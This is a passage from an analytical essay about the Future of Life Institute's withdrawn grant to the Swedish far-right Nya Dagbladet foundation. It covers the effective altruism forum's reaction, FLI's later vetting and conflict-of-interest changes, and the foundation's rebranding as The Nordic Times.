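The praise was somewhat too generous. The first possibility closely matches FLI's account, but Expo had not misrepresented the case. It had described the letter accurately and reported that FLI had paid nothing. One of FLI's early critics made this objection, and also argued that it was worse than mildly embarrassing for a far-right newspaper's foundation to reach the fifth of seven steps.

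Expo's article already included the lawyers' claim that FLI had dropped the grant after due diligence. Readers had good reason to be cautious about this claim, but it was the kind of innocent explanation Jason thought FLI would have offered if it had one. He noticed the lawyers' letter but read it mainly as a vague hint at a defamation claim.

### The mood changes

The discussion changed quickly after FLI published a fuller statement admitting poor vetting. One member thought that "some of us owe FLI an apology" for assuming heinous intentions behind a simple, if dumb, mistake. Another wrote that FLI had done nothing wrong and called effective altruists "a seething hive of anger-addled impatient fools". A comment by titotal that still defended the criticism of FLI's first statement got so many downvotes that at one point the forum hid it and its replies, including Bensinger's timeline. A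 reader asked people to stop downvoting it.

A commenter who had written one of the longest early attacks on FLI accepted that ignorance was the correct explanation. The commenter retracted several claims, including that the lawyers had seemed to confirm a decision to fund the newspaper and that outsiders might "correctly" infer that FLI had knowingly promised money to a far-right organisation. However, the commenter did not regret writing the comment and argued that emotional responses should not count as wrong.

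Bensinger, who worked in communications himself, mainly complained that people expected a response from FLI too soon. Hashim had expressed puzzlement at FLI's silence less than two and a half hours after the first forum post, when it was 9:46 a.m. in Boston, where FLI is based. Bensinger called this "frankly absurd" and thought that members owed several apologies.

He also argued that the forum had "trapped" FLI because members wanted an answer extremely quickly but also wanted it to be exhaustive, free of factual errors and full of empathy. The early comments support this, since Hashim had asked for a full explanation of "what exactly happened" on the first morning. Haste may well explain why Tegmark's first statement left out the letter and his brother. It is less likely to explain the passages attacking Expo and defending the newspaper's standing, which made the statement longer.

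Bensinger suspected that at least some members had condemned FLI early and overconfidently to protect the movement's reputation. What they wrote provides some evidence for this. The person who wrote the long early attack had warned of "massive reputational issues" for a movement under intense scrutiny, but was also plainly angry.

### Hashim's apology

Hashim answered Bensinger by apologising a second time. He agreed that he had been "too hasty to call for a response" and wrote that he should have had more empathy for FLI's situation. He explained that he had not meant to sacrifice FLI for the sake of public relations. He was upset, and after the Bostrom affair he worried that some people in the movement were racist or insensitive about race. He had wanted to make clear, particularly to other non-white people who felt as he did, that effective altruism wasn't racist.

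He took back some of what he had said, but he still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far without anyone flagging it, and he thought FLI should have told Expo more.

Many members welcomed the apology, but it started another argument about his job. One critic said that hovering over his name showed "Head of Communications at CEA", so his comments carried weight even if he said he was speaking personally. The critic advised him to get an anonymous account if he wanted to "shoot from the hip". Another recalled that the centre had not commented on FTX until 12 November, four days after it collapsed, and thought the centre should have had more sympathy for a smaller organisation in trouble. A third found his explanation unconvincing, arguing that wanting to show people that the movement isn't racist is itself a concern about its image.

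Bensinger disagreed with part of this. He wanted people at effective altruist organisations to speak more freely in their own names, and he believed that those who knew of Bankman-Fried's bad record had kept far too quiet. He objected to the confident claims and the rush, not to a communications officer criticising another organisation. He seems right. A rule that staff must settle their complaints in private would have served FTX well, and Hashim's comment would have been unobjectionable if he had been a little more patient.

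Habiba Banu, another member, thought Bensinger had himself been unfair to Hashim. Bensinger originally wrote in his timeline that Hashim saw "no reason" for FLI's silence, although Hashim had allowed that there might be reasons he didn't know about. The timeline also left out Hashim's first apology to Tegmark. Bensinger changed the wording and thanked Banu for the rest of her criticism.

### The case for the critics

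Bensinger's timeline begins with Expo's article. One commenter argued that it should also include November, when FLI says it turned the foundation down, and 15 December, when FLI learned that Expo was interested. On this view, FLI had four weeks to prepare something like its later statement, and people who had expected better did not owe it an apology.

Jason explained that he had used "stonewalling" to mean FLI's treatment of Expo since December, and he agreed that it would be "ridiculous" to hold two hours of silence against an organisation, especially over a holiday weekend. Bensinger at first doubted this explanation because Jason's paragraph was about a public statement, but he accepted it and corrected his timeline on 21 January. Jason apologised to FLI and the forum for being unclear.

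Bensinger had skimmed the first thread on 13 and 14 January without realising that the article was only hours old, and comments like Jason's gave him the impression that Tegmark was taking strangely long to reply. He wrote that he would still have disagreed with a commenter who blamed FLI for its silence in December, but would not have found the forum's response embarrassing. FLI deserved criticism for how it had dealt with Expo, but readers of the first thread could easily think it was being criticised for not answering the forum for a morning.

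Titotal claimed that the criticism had done FLI a favour, because the final statement would have been "a lot worse" without it. An opponent replied that there had been no misconduct, and that accusing a charity of secretly financing Nazis was the opposite of a favour. Titotal then called the remark about a favour "unnecessarily glib" and agreed that some people had been far too quick to assume malice, but still defended the criticism of the first statement.

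Titotal was probably right that the criticism improved FLI's statement. FLI dropped the passages that forum members had attacked and answered several of their questions. But they could attack those passages only after Tegmark posted them on the evening of 14 January. The improvement is therefore good justification for what forum members wrote after that, but does little to justify the accusations they made before he replied.

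Banu defended the anger. She thought people should be able to say they are hurt when an organisation seems to have done something egregious, even if some go too far. She also thought that those closest to an issue find it hardest to express their feelings in terms everyone else finds acceptable.

Bensinger did not object to strong feelings, and he drafted a comment that he wished Hashim had written. In it, the writer is just as horrified, but admits that one news article is limited evidence and promises to upvote FLI's reply whatever it says, so that people will see it. Banu liked the draft but estimated that an upset person might need half a working day to write something like it. She worried that such a high standard would keep people out of the discussion. Bensinger accepted that it would prevent some comments but thought the extra rigour was more important in this case.

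Members also argued about double standards. Hashim and Jason had both hedged their comments, and one member asked why nobody defended the comments as technically true, as people had defended Bostrom's apology a few days earlier. Another replied that avoiding false statements isn't the same as trying to find out what happened, and that Hashim's comment, though properly hedged, was mainly a condemnation. That reply is reasonable, but the question was fair too, because Hashim's first comment, read carefully, contained very little to correct.

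### Members who remained unconvinced

A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that several people were moving too quickly from condemning FLI to deciding that it had done nothing wrong. The commenter who had run nonprofits compared the case to a hypothetical one in which Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to Infowars, the American conspiracy site, and withdrew it after due diligence. The commenter thought people would be glad that somebody had caught it, but would still want to know how anyone had thought it a good idea. The commenter, whose own organisation had received money from FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, feared that community members' trust in one another was blinding them to a deeper problem.

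Someone who shared this dissatisfaction wrote that they didn't understand how things had gone wrong and so didn't "feel sure they've been fixed". Others went further and still felt that FLI had lied to them.

One member found the controversy distracting, so they blocked all news of it for a month and set a calendar reminder to look again. When they returned, they found no new information on the forum or through Google. They were sorry about the vitriol FLI had faced, but remained "more than a bit worried" about how it had come so close to making the grant. They could only hope that FLI had a good explanation it couldn't share or had quietly improved its grantmaking, but another member doubted both.

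These members had the stronger argument about the grant. FLI's statement gave good reason to drop the theory that it had knowingly backed Nazis, but it left open who had screened the newspaper and why the proposal had appealed to them. Someone could fully accept Bensinger's criticism of the forum and still want answers to those questions.

### The forum's effect on FLI and later mentions

The member who had called the others impatient fools feared lasting damage, arguing that FLI would have to protect itself from its own supporters and that other funders who had watched would avoid promising newcomers and good ideas that might look bad. Another commenter doubted that the forum had done much to spread the story, pointing to Twitter and VICE World News. VICE had its own copy of the letter, so it would probably have published much the same article without the forum.

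In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Max Tegmark* had a short "Controversy" section covering the letter, his brother's articles and FLI's reply. It still presented his signing of the letter as an allegation, although FLI had acknowledged the letter within a week of Expo's report.

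## The changes FLI announced, and what can be checked

At the end of its January statement, FLI announced some changes to how it made grants, but it gave no deadline and did not promise to report on them. The member who returned to the forum after a month was looking for signs that FLI had made such changes.

### The promises of January 2023

The Future of Life Institute's clearest promise was to "request and evaluate more information" about an unfamiliar organisation, its personnel and its history before taking a proposal further. It exempted organisations that were "already well-known to FLI or clearly unexceptionable", such as major universities. It also said it was working on more internal review and, "in appropriate cases", external review, but did not explain who would conduct the reviews or which cases would be appropriate.

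The extra information would help at step 2, the initial vetting, where FLI had taken Nya Dagbladet for a "right-of-center" newspaper. In effect, FLI promised to do some of step 5 before telling an applicant to expect money. Questions about personnel and history would have been the right ones to ask in 2022, because they would have led FLI to Andersson and, through him, to the National Democrats.

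FLI had asked for some of this information years earlier. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), written for that year's research programme, required foreign institutions to supply their founding law or charter and a list of key staff and board members. But FLI wanted these only after awarding a grant, to establish that the recipient was equivalent to a nonprofit. The 2023 promise was therefore mainly to look at such details earlier, and to check them for more than legal status.

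Nya Dagbladet's editors would have filled in a longer form themselves, and FLI says the newspaper plays down its extremism. The promise would therefore have made a difference only if someone at FLI had checked the answers against other sources.

The exemption is reasonable for a large university such as MIT, whose existence needs no checking. The criterion "well-known to FLI" is riskier, because it depends on who at FLI knows the applicant and how. If Tegmark trusted the newspaper because his brother wrote for it, a similar applicant might seem familiar enough to skip the extra questions. FLI says it did not know what the newspaper was like, so the foundation should have counted as unfamiliar. But nothing in the exemption makes a personal connection a reason to check more carefully.

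More internal review might have brought in someone outside the three-person grants team. It is less clear how external review would have prevented the mistake. In 2015, outside experts in AI, law and economics assessed the proposals, and FLI warned applicants that it might still turn them down after peer review, "however positive" it had been before. Experts like these can judge a research plan but would not necessarily recognise a Swedish far-right newspaper, so FLI would have done better in 2022 to ask a well-informed Swede.

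### What the critics wanted

The commenter who had run nonprofits asked for a root-cause analysis, an account of how the mistake happened and what allowed it. FLI said it was reviewing its procedures, and that review may have included such an analysis, but FLI did not promise to publish one. Without a published analysis, outsiders can't tell whether FLI's reviewer missed the warning signs or dismissed them, so they can't tell whether more information about applicants is the right remedy.

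FLI also did not promise to publish its November correspondence with the foundation, which the same commenter had requested. In planning to strengthen the earlier vetting, FLI assumes that the later check worked, and those letters could confirm this.

Forum members also asked for clearer letters of intent. One expected FLI to start explaining in its letters how far a proposal had got, which would help applicants too. Another pointed out that an applicant who asks for a formal letter probably wants to show it to someone else, so the standard text should warn readers that FLI may still refuse to pay. A third said that, as a funder, they would leave the conditions out so that an official would be less likely to refuse registration, and perhaps tell the applicant about them separately. That would mislead the official, which is a good argument for including the warning.

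FLI defended its letters as normal practice and promised no changes to them, though this would have been the easiest change to make. One sentence saying that payment depended on further checks and a signed contract would have made Tegmark's letter accurate and Expo's story much weaker.

FLI's accounting gives it another reason to state its conditions. According to the notes to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI records a grant as an expense when it makes an unconditional promise, "which generally occurs when the grantee is notified". It records a conditional grant once the recipient has substantially met the conditions. The Nya Dagbladet foundation met the only condition in Tegmark's letter on 20 October 2022. A bookkeeper who applied the 2025 rule and had only the letter might have recorded a $100,000 grant that day. FLI could answer that it had declared an intention and not made a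 promise, a distinction accountants also draw, but it would not have needed to if the letter had listed all its conditions.

The critics objected to the family tie but did not agree on a rule for such cases. The usual rule is recusal, meaning the person with the tie takes no part in the decision. FLI did not mention recusal in January 2023, presumably because it had just answered "No" to the question of nepotism. It adopted a recusal rule the following year.

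### Recusal under the 2024 policy

The conflict-of-interest policy that the Future of Life Institute adopted in February 2024 requires anyone who reports a potential conflict to leave the meeting while the others discuss and vote on whether a conflict exists. If they find one, the person may give further information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote on the transaction. The minutes must record who disclosed what, what the others decided and who was present. Directors, officers and members of board committees must also sign an acknowledgement of the policy every year.

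The policy begins with a broader rule that nobody may use a position at FLI "for the benefit of friends or relatives". The rule applies to all decisions, including those the detailed procedures don't cover, and is not limited to money.

If Tegmark had followed these rules in 2022, his colleagues would have had a reason to read the newspaper before approving anything, even if they found no conflict of interest. That might have helped more than his absence from the vote.

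The policy has two gaps that matter for grants. Its definitions count staff as "interested persons", but only directors, officers and committee members must disclose potential conflicts and make the yearly acknowledgement. A grants manager whose sister worked for an applicant would be covered only by the general rule. The procedure is also written for a meeting of the board or a committee, but FLI has not said whether its grants team counts as a committee or which grants go to the board.

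The Swedish proposal probably did not prompt the policy. FLI has not linked the two, and parts of the text cover other matters, such as employees shared with another organisation and jointly developed projects. FLI has had growing reason to consider these. Its 2025 accounts list seven other nonprofits on whose boards its executive director sits. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, gave FLI $45.2 million that year, nearly all of its income. With these ties, FLI would need a conflict-of-interest policy even if the Nya Dagbladet proposal had never been made.

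The Future of Life Institute links to the policy on its finances page, under the heading "Conflicts of interest". The rest of that passage is about whether donors influence the institute's positions, and it does not mention family ties.

Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, is no longer treasurer. ProPublica's summary of the 2023 tax return lists her as secretary and Aguirre as treasurer, and FLI has not said why the two swapped roles. The couple still held two of the five board seats. The "conflict of interest transactions" noted for 2022 do not appear in the summaries for 2023 or 2024. That could reflect fewer reportable transactions, but it is not evidence about unpaid family connections.

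### What FLI has published about its grants since

FLI's later publications contain little about how it checks applicants. Its *Annual Report 2023* names 16 recipients of grants ranging from $22,000 to almost $1.9 million. Most are AI safety groups, policy organisations or university centres, and none is a newspaper. The report does not mention the Swedish proposal or any change in vetting. The grants section of the *Annual Report 2024* (2026) does not describe vetting either. FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains where to find open programmes and which address to write to, but not what FLI will want to know about applicants.

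This silence is not evidence that FLI broke its promises. A funder can have good reasons to keep its screening private, because a published checklist would help dishonest applicants prepare. FLI may well have introduced a new form in February 2023 and used it ever since.

The lists of respectable recipients are also not evidence that FLI kept its promises. Its 2022 report looks just as respectable, because a rejected proposal does not appear in a list of grants. FLI could come equally close to another bad grant, and readers of its annual reports would not notice.

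The reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 each list only one employee with "grants" in their job title, Andrea Berman, who was already on the team that handled applications before the controversy. If FLI added internal review, it probably used people with other main duties. The amounts have grown. FLI spent about $8.4 million on grantmaking in 2024, and its accounts show $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2025. The auditors approved those accounts but expressly gave no opinion on how well FLI's internal controls worked. Such an opinion would have covered money and record-keeping, not a recipient's politics.

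FLI continued to fund journalism after the controversy. In 2024 it gave $150,000 to Tarbell, which supports reporters who cover AI, for original reporting on AI's harms. The Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) describes a $350,000 grant for the Californian newsroom and its partner The Markup to investigate who controls AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) announced $487,000 for a project on AI's threats to society and stated that FLI had no editorial control over the reporting.

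All three grants have a stated subject related to AI, whereas Andersson told the Swedish authority only that the American money was for independent journalism. Established newsrooms are also much easier to check than a foundation a few weeks old. A reviewer might consider them "clearly unexceptionable" and skip the additional questions, so grants to them are a poor test of the promise. The promise not to interfere with the Bureau's reporting protects its independence, but it also makes the choice of recipient more important, because FLI can't correct the coverage afterwards.

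The Future of Life Institute (FLI) almost certainly made a much larger media grant before it considered the Swedish one, though the date of its web page could suggest otherwise. FLI's *Improve the News Foundation* (2024) records $3.25 million in general support for a nonprofit that wants to help people understand controversies. FLI published the page in April 2024, but Intellispect, a website that presents data from tax filings, lists a grant of the same size to the same foundation in 2021, when FLI reported grants to only three organisations.

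Tegmark is president of both organisations, according to *Max Tegmark*, a profile on the Improve the News website. FLI's page about the grant doesn't mention this. There is no sign that he profited from the grant, and a founder may sensibly put related work into a separate charity. But if FLI proposed such a grant today, the 2024 policy would require him to disclose a potential conflict, because he would have a duty to the recipient as well as to FLI. The minutes of that decision would be much better evidence than the policy of whether FLI takes recusal seriously.

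Some of FLI's newer programmes attract applicants who are harder to check. The grant-writing software company Granted lists FLI's Digital Media Accelerator, which supports online creators who explain developments in AI. Someone with a video channel may have no board, charter or accounts to examine, so a reviewer would have to watch their older videos instead. FLI's 2023 promise was also about "organizations".

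FLI also invited proposals on how AI might affect the United Nations' development goals. It received more than 100, mostly from poorer countries, and awarded ten grants of $15,000 each in 2024. Fully investigating every applicant would cost too much for grants this small. FLI could reasonably start with a quick search on each finalist and keep fuller investigations for larger grants.

Only one recent call mentions checks on recipients. *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges* offers $30,000 to $300,000 for religious projects on AI and requires "legal and compliance checks" for grants to organisations outside the United States, according to an AI-generated summary. FLI had similar requirements in 2015, so these checks are probably not a result of the controversy. They would not have stopped the Swedish grant on their own, because the recipient foundation was properly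 registered and ethnopluralism is legal.

### The foundation under a new name

The foundation that FLI turned down changed its name to the Nordic Independent Media Foundation in December 2023, as Expo reported in 2025. Andersson was still its registered president. He and his colleague Isac Boman also ran *The Nordic Times*, an English-language news site founded in 2022. The site calls itself the first completely independent international newspaper in English based in the Nordic countries.

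Expo compared the two sites on several randomly chosen days and found the same top stories, in Swedish on Nya Dagbladet and in English on *The Nordic Times*. Most of the articles were direct translations. But the sites did not refer to each other on social media, and *The Nordic Times* rarely mentioned Nya Dagbladet except as a source. It listed its publisher as "Per Andersson", whom Expo could not find in any official documents of the company that owns both titles. He is very probably Markus Andersson, whose full registered name is Per Markus Andersson. A Chinese news site had used that full name when it called him the editor of *The Nordic Times*. *The Nordic Times* refused to comment when Expo asked.

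Foreign journalists have missed the connection. Expo found that international media had used *The Nordic Times* as a source more than 15 times. Several Italian outlets relied on it in late 2024 for a story about Gothenburg needing 30,000 graves in case of war. In January 2025 the European news site Euractiv cited it alongside Reuters. The Australian journalist Grant Wyeth, who used one of its articles, told Expo that he had easily spotted the columnists' conservative leanings but not the link to the Swedish far right.

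Mathilda Åkerlund, the media researcher, thinks the owners hide the link between the two sites because Andersson's past would put off foreign editors. Her inference is plausible. It is less clear why the foundation changed its name. The bad publicity about FLI 11 months earlier may have prompted the change, but a publisher expanding into English might want an English name anyway. Expo did not report that the renamed foundation had applied to FLI or any other American funder.

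Suppose it did apply, for a project on nuclear weapons in the Nordic countries. It could show a reviewer a registered Swedish foundation, a professional-looking news site in English and citations in well-known media. On its website, the foundation complains that a few conglomerates control the Nordic media and that this harms democracy, a concern many respectable people share. In 2022, FLI could at least tell from the name "Nya Dagbladet Foundation" which newspaper to look up. A search for the new name might lead only to material that its owners had written.

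| Check | What a reviewer would probably find |
|---|---|
| Read the front page of *The Nordic Times* | Mostly ordinary Nordic news |
| Look through its topic headings | "The Globalist Agenda" and "The COVID Repression", among others |
| Search for mentions in other media | Citations that make the site look reputable |
| Search for the publisher, "Per Andersson" | Nothing useful, since the name is common and incomplete |
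| Look up the owner, Aeon Media, in company records | Markus Andersson as president, and from there Nya Dagbladet, the group's only other outlet |
| Get the foundation's board members and earlier names from the Swedish authority | Andersson again, and the name Nya Dagbladet |
| Ask a Swede who follows the media | The resemblance to Nya Dagbladet, and who Andersson is |

The topic headings should make a careful reader suspicious, but they would not identify the owners. The company records are more useful, and a reviewer could find them without much skill because *The Nordic Times* says on its website that it belongs to the Aeon Media Group. Expo also examined user names in the websites' metadata, which a funder does not need to do.

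The questions FLI promised in 2023 to ask address the right topics. "Organization" should include the owner and any sister publications, "personnel" should include the board, and "history" should include the earlier name. But a reviewer who relied on the applicant's answers might learn only about Per Andersson and a news site founded in 2022. The reviewer would have to get the board list from the authority instead.

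The link between Nya Dagbladet and *The Nordic Times* is much easier to find if you already know about Nya Dagbladet. Rachel Adjogah, an American computer scientist who did, wrote about the link in January 2023, soon after Expo's first article. She had noticed that Newsweek cited *The Nordic Times* in an article about a Swedish history series. A funder would start with the unfamiliar English name and have to trace it to Nya Dagbladet.

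FLI has dealt with this foundation before, which gives it an advantage over other funders. A Swedish organisation keeps its registration number when it changes its name, so FLI could keep the numbers of applicants it has rejected and recognise them under a new name. Other funders could ask the County Administrative Board in Dalarna for the foundation's file, which should contain the old name and probably still includes Tegmark's letter.
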